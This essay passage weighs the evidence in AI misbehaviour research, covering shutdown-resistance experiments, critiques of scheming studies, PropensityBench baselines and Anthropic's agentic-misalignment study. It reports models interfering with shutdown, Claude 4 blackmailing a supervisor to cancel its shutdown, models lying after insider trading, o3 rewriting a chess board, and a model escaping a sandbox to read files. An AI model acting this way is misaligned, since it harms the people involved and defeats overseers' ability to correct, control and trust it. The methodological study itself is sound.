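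The teams disagree less than the public argument suggests. A member of Schlatter's team has said that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that they also attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks. *Position* separates claims about what a model does from claims about the consequences and claims about the internal cause. Each needs its own kind of evidence. The evidence here supports the charge that these models often interfere with shutdown in this scenario, but not the charge that they do so to preserve themselves.

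"Innocent" is therefore a little generous, because an agent that disables its off switch is a serious problem for anyone trying to stop it, whatever the reason. The remedy does depend on the reason, though. A developer can fix unclear instructions by rewriting them, but a model that resists shutdown to preserve itself might do so under any wording. Thorstad adds that a single harmless task is a weak basis for predicting what a model would do when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

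### What the chimpanzees were signing

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the story became famous. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

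Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same weaknesses in research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, but they object that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms.

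Their example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, and the prompts and transcript are not public. The accusation is therefore based on one run, selected from an unknown number of attempts, in which a person took part.

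The criticism of control conditions applies even to studies with thousands of runs. A *null hypothesis* is the ordinary explanation that an experiment tries to rule out. Summerfield and colleagues complain that many scheming studies implicitly take perfect behaviour as the null hypothesis. A randomly sampled model makes mistakes, so it will eventually fall short of perfection even without a hidden goal. Their example is a study of cheating at chess. They accept its claim about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be poor moves.

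One suggested control is to compare a menacing scenario with a harmless one that has the same structure. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers over desserts as often as over shutdown, the shutdown experiment shows only that models waver when their instructions conflict.

A proper comparison needs many more runs. Suppose a model disobeys in 8% of runs of the shutdown version and 5% of runs of the dessert version. Refuting the hypothesis of perfect behaviour takes one bad run, and 36 runs of the shutdown version give a 95% chance of seeing one. Showing that the model disobeys more often in the shutdown version, with 90% power, takes about 1,400 runs of each version, so a watchdog that can choose its null hypothesis has an incentive to test against perfect behaviour.

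Some studies have a usable baseline. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, which gives agents a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. Pressure therefore accounts for about 28 percentage points, and the other 18.6 need another explanation. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute the full 46.9% to pressure. The benchmark also tested giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, which raised o4-mini's misuse rate from 15.8% to 59.3% even though the model still had information about the consequences.

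*Position* provides a baseline for emergent misalignment. With averaged judge scores, its small Llama model had a misalignment rate of 5.9% after training on harmless tastes and 4.5% after training on crude but innocuous material. If another team trains a model on bad medical advice and gets 6%, it can't assume the advice was the cause, because almost any unusual training might have had the same effect.

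### Blackmail with the other exits closed

The best-known target of this criticism is Anthropic's 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, where a model acting for a company harms the company or its staff. In the version that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

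Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the researchers shaped the story to rule out other ways of reaching the goal and to put strong pressure on the model. A high blackmail rate is a real result for this story, and extra runs would measure it more precisely. But they wouldn't help to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where it could object, ask a colleague or do nothing.

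But Anthropic did include an important control, in which the model had no assigned goal and the emails described its replacement as having the same goals as itself. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown experiment, the misbehaviour disappeared when the conflict between instructions was removed. Much of the blackmail remained in Anthropic's control, so conflicting instructions explain it less well than they explain the shutdown misbehaviour.

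That doesn't establish a survival instinct either. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Others doubted the claim about the replacement's goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. A version with a legitimate way to object would directly test the criticism that the scenario left models no other options. If blackmail became rare in that version, the original rate would mostly measure what models do when they have no alternative.

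### Does precaution need a rate?

Researchers who publish such demonstrations can fairly reply that they often don't claim to know how common a behaviour is. One team that got a model to trade on inside information and lie about it called the result "an existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. The argument is that if a single case could be disastrous, it is enough to know that the behaviour can happen, and waiting for a precise rate could mean acting too late.

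Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One wrong call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and we can tell which only from a pattern of wrong calls. They also warn against accepting weaker evidence because the feared outcome is worse, since this encourages groupthink and could damage the field's credibility. They think a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous, because people can tell a compliant model what to do.

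Both sides are partly right, and the cost of the precaution decides between them. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times a year, and one blackmail attempt would cost it $500,000. Having a person approve certain emails costs $5,000 a year and prevents the blackmail. The approval step pays for itself if the misbehaviour rate is above

$5,000 / (10,000 × $500,000) = 1 in a million

The company doesn't need to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 10%. But if the only remedy were to give up an agent that earns $5 million a year, the break-even rate would be 0.1%, and a demonstration in a fictional office would not show whether the real rate is higher.

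Even an easy precaution needs more justification than a single example of the behaviour. The case for it is much stronger if the behaviour appeared in the second setup somebody tried, in a scenario that resembles real use, than if it took a million attempts to find. The stakes should affect how much evidence the company requires before it acts, but not its estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

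Sometimes a problem is so easy to fix that how often it occurs hardly matters. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. One such incident is enough reason for whoever runs the sandbox to fix the vulnerability.
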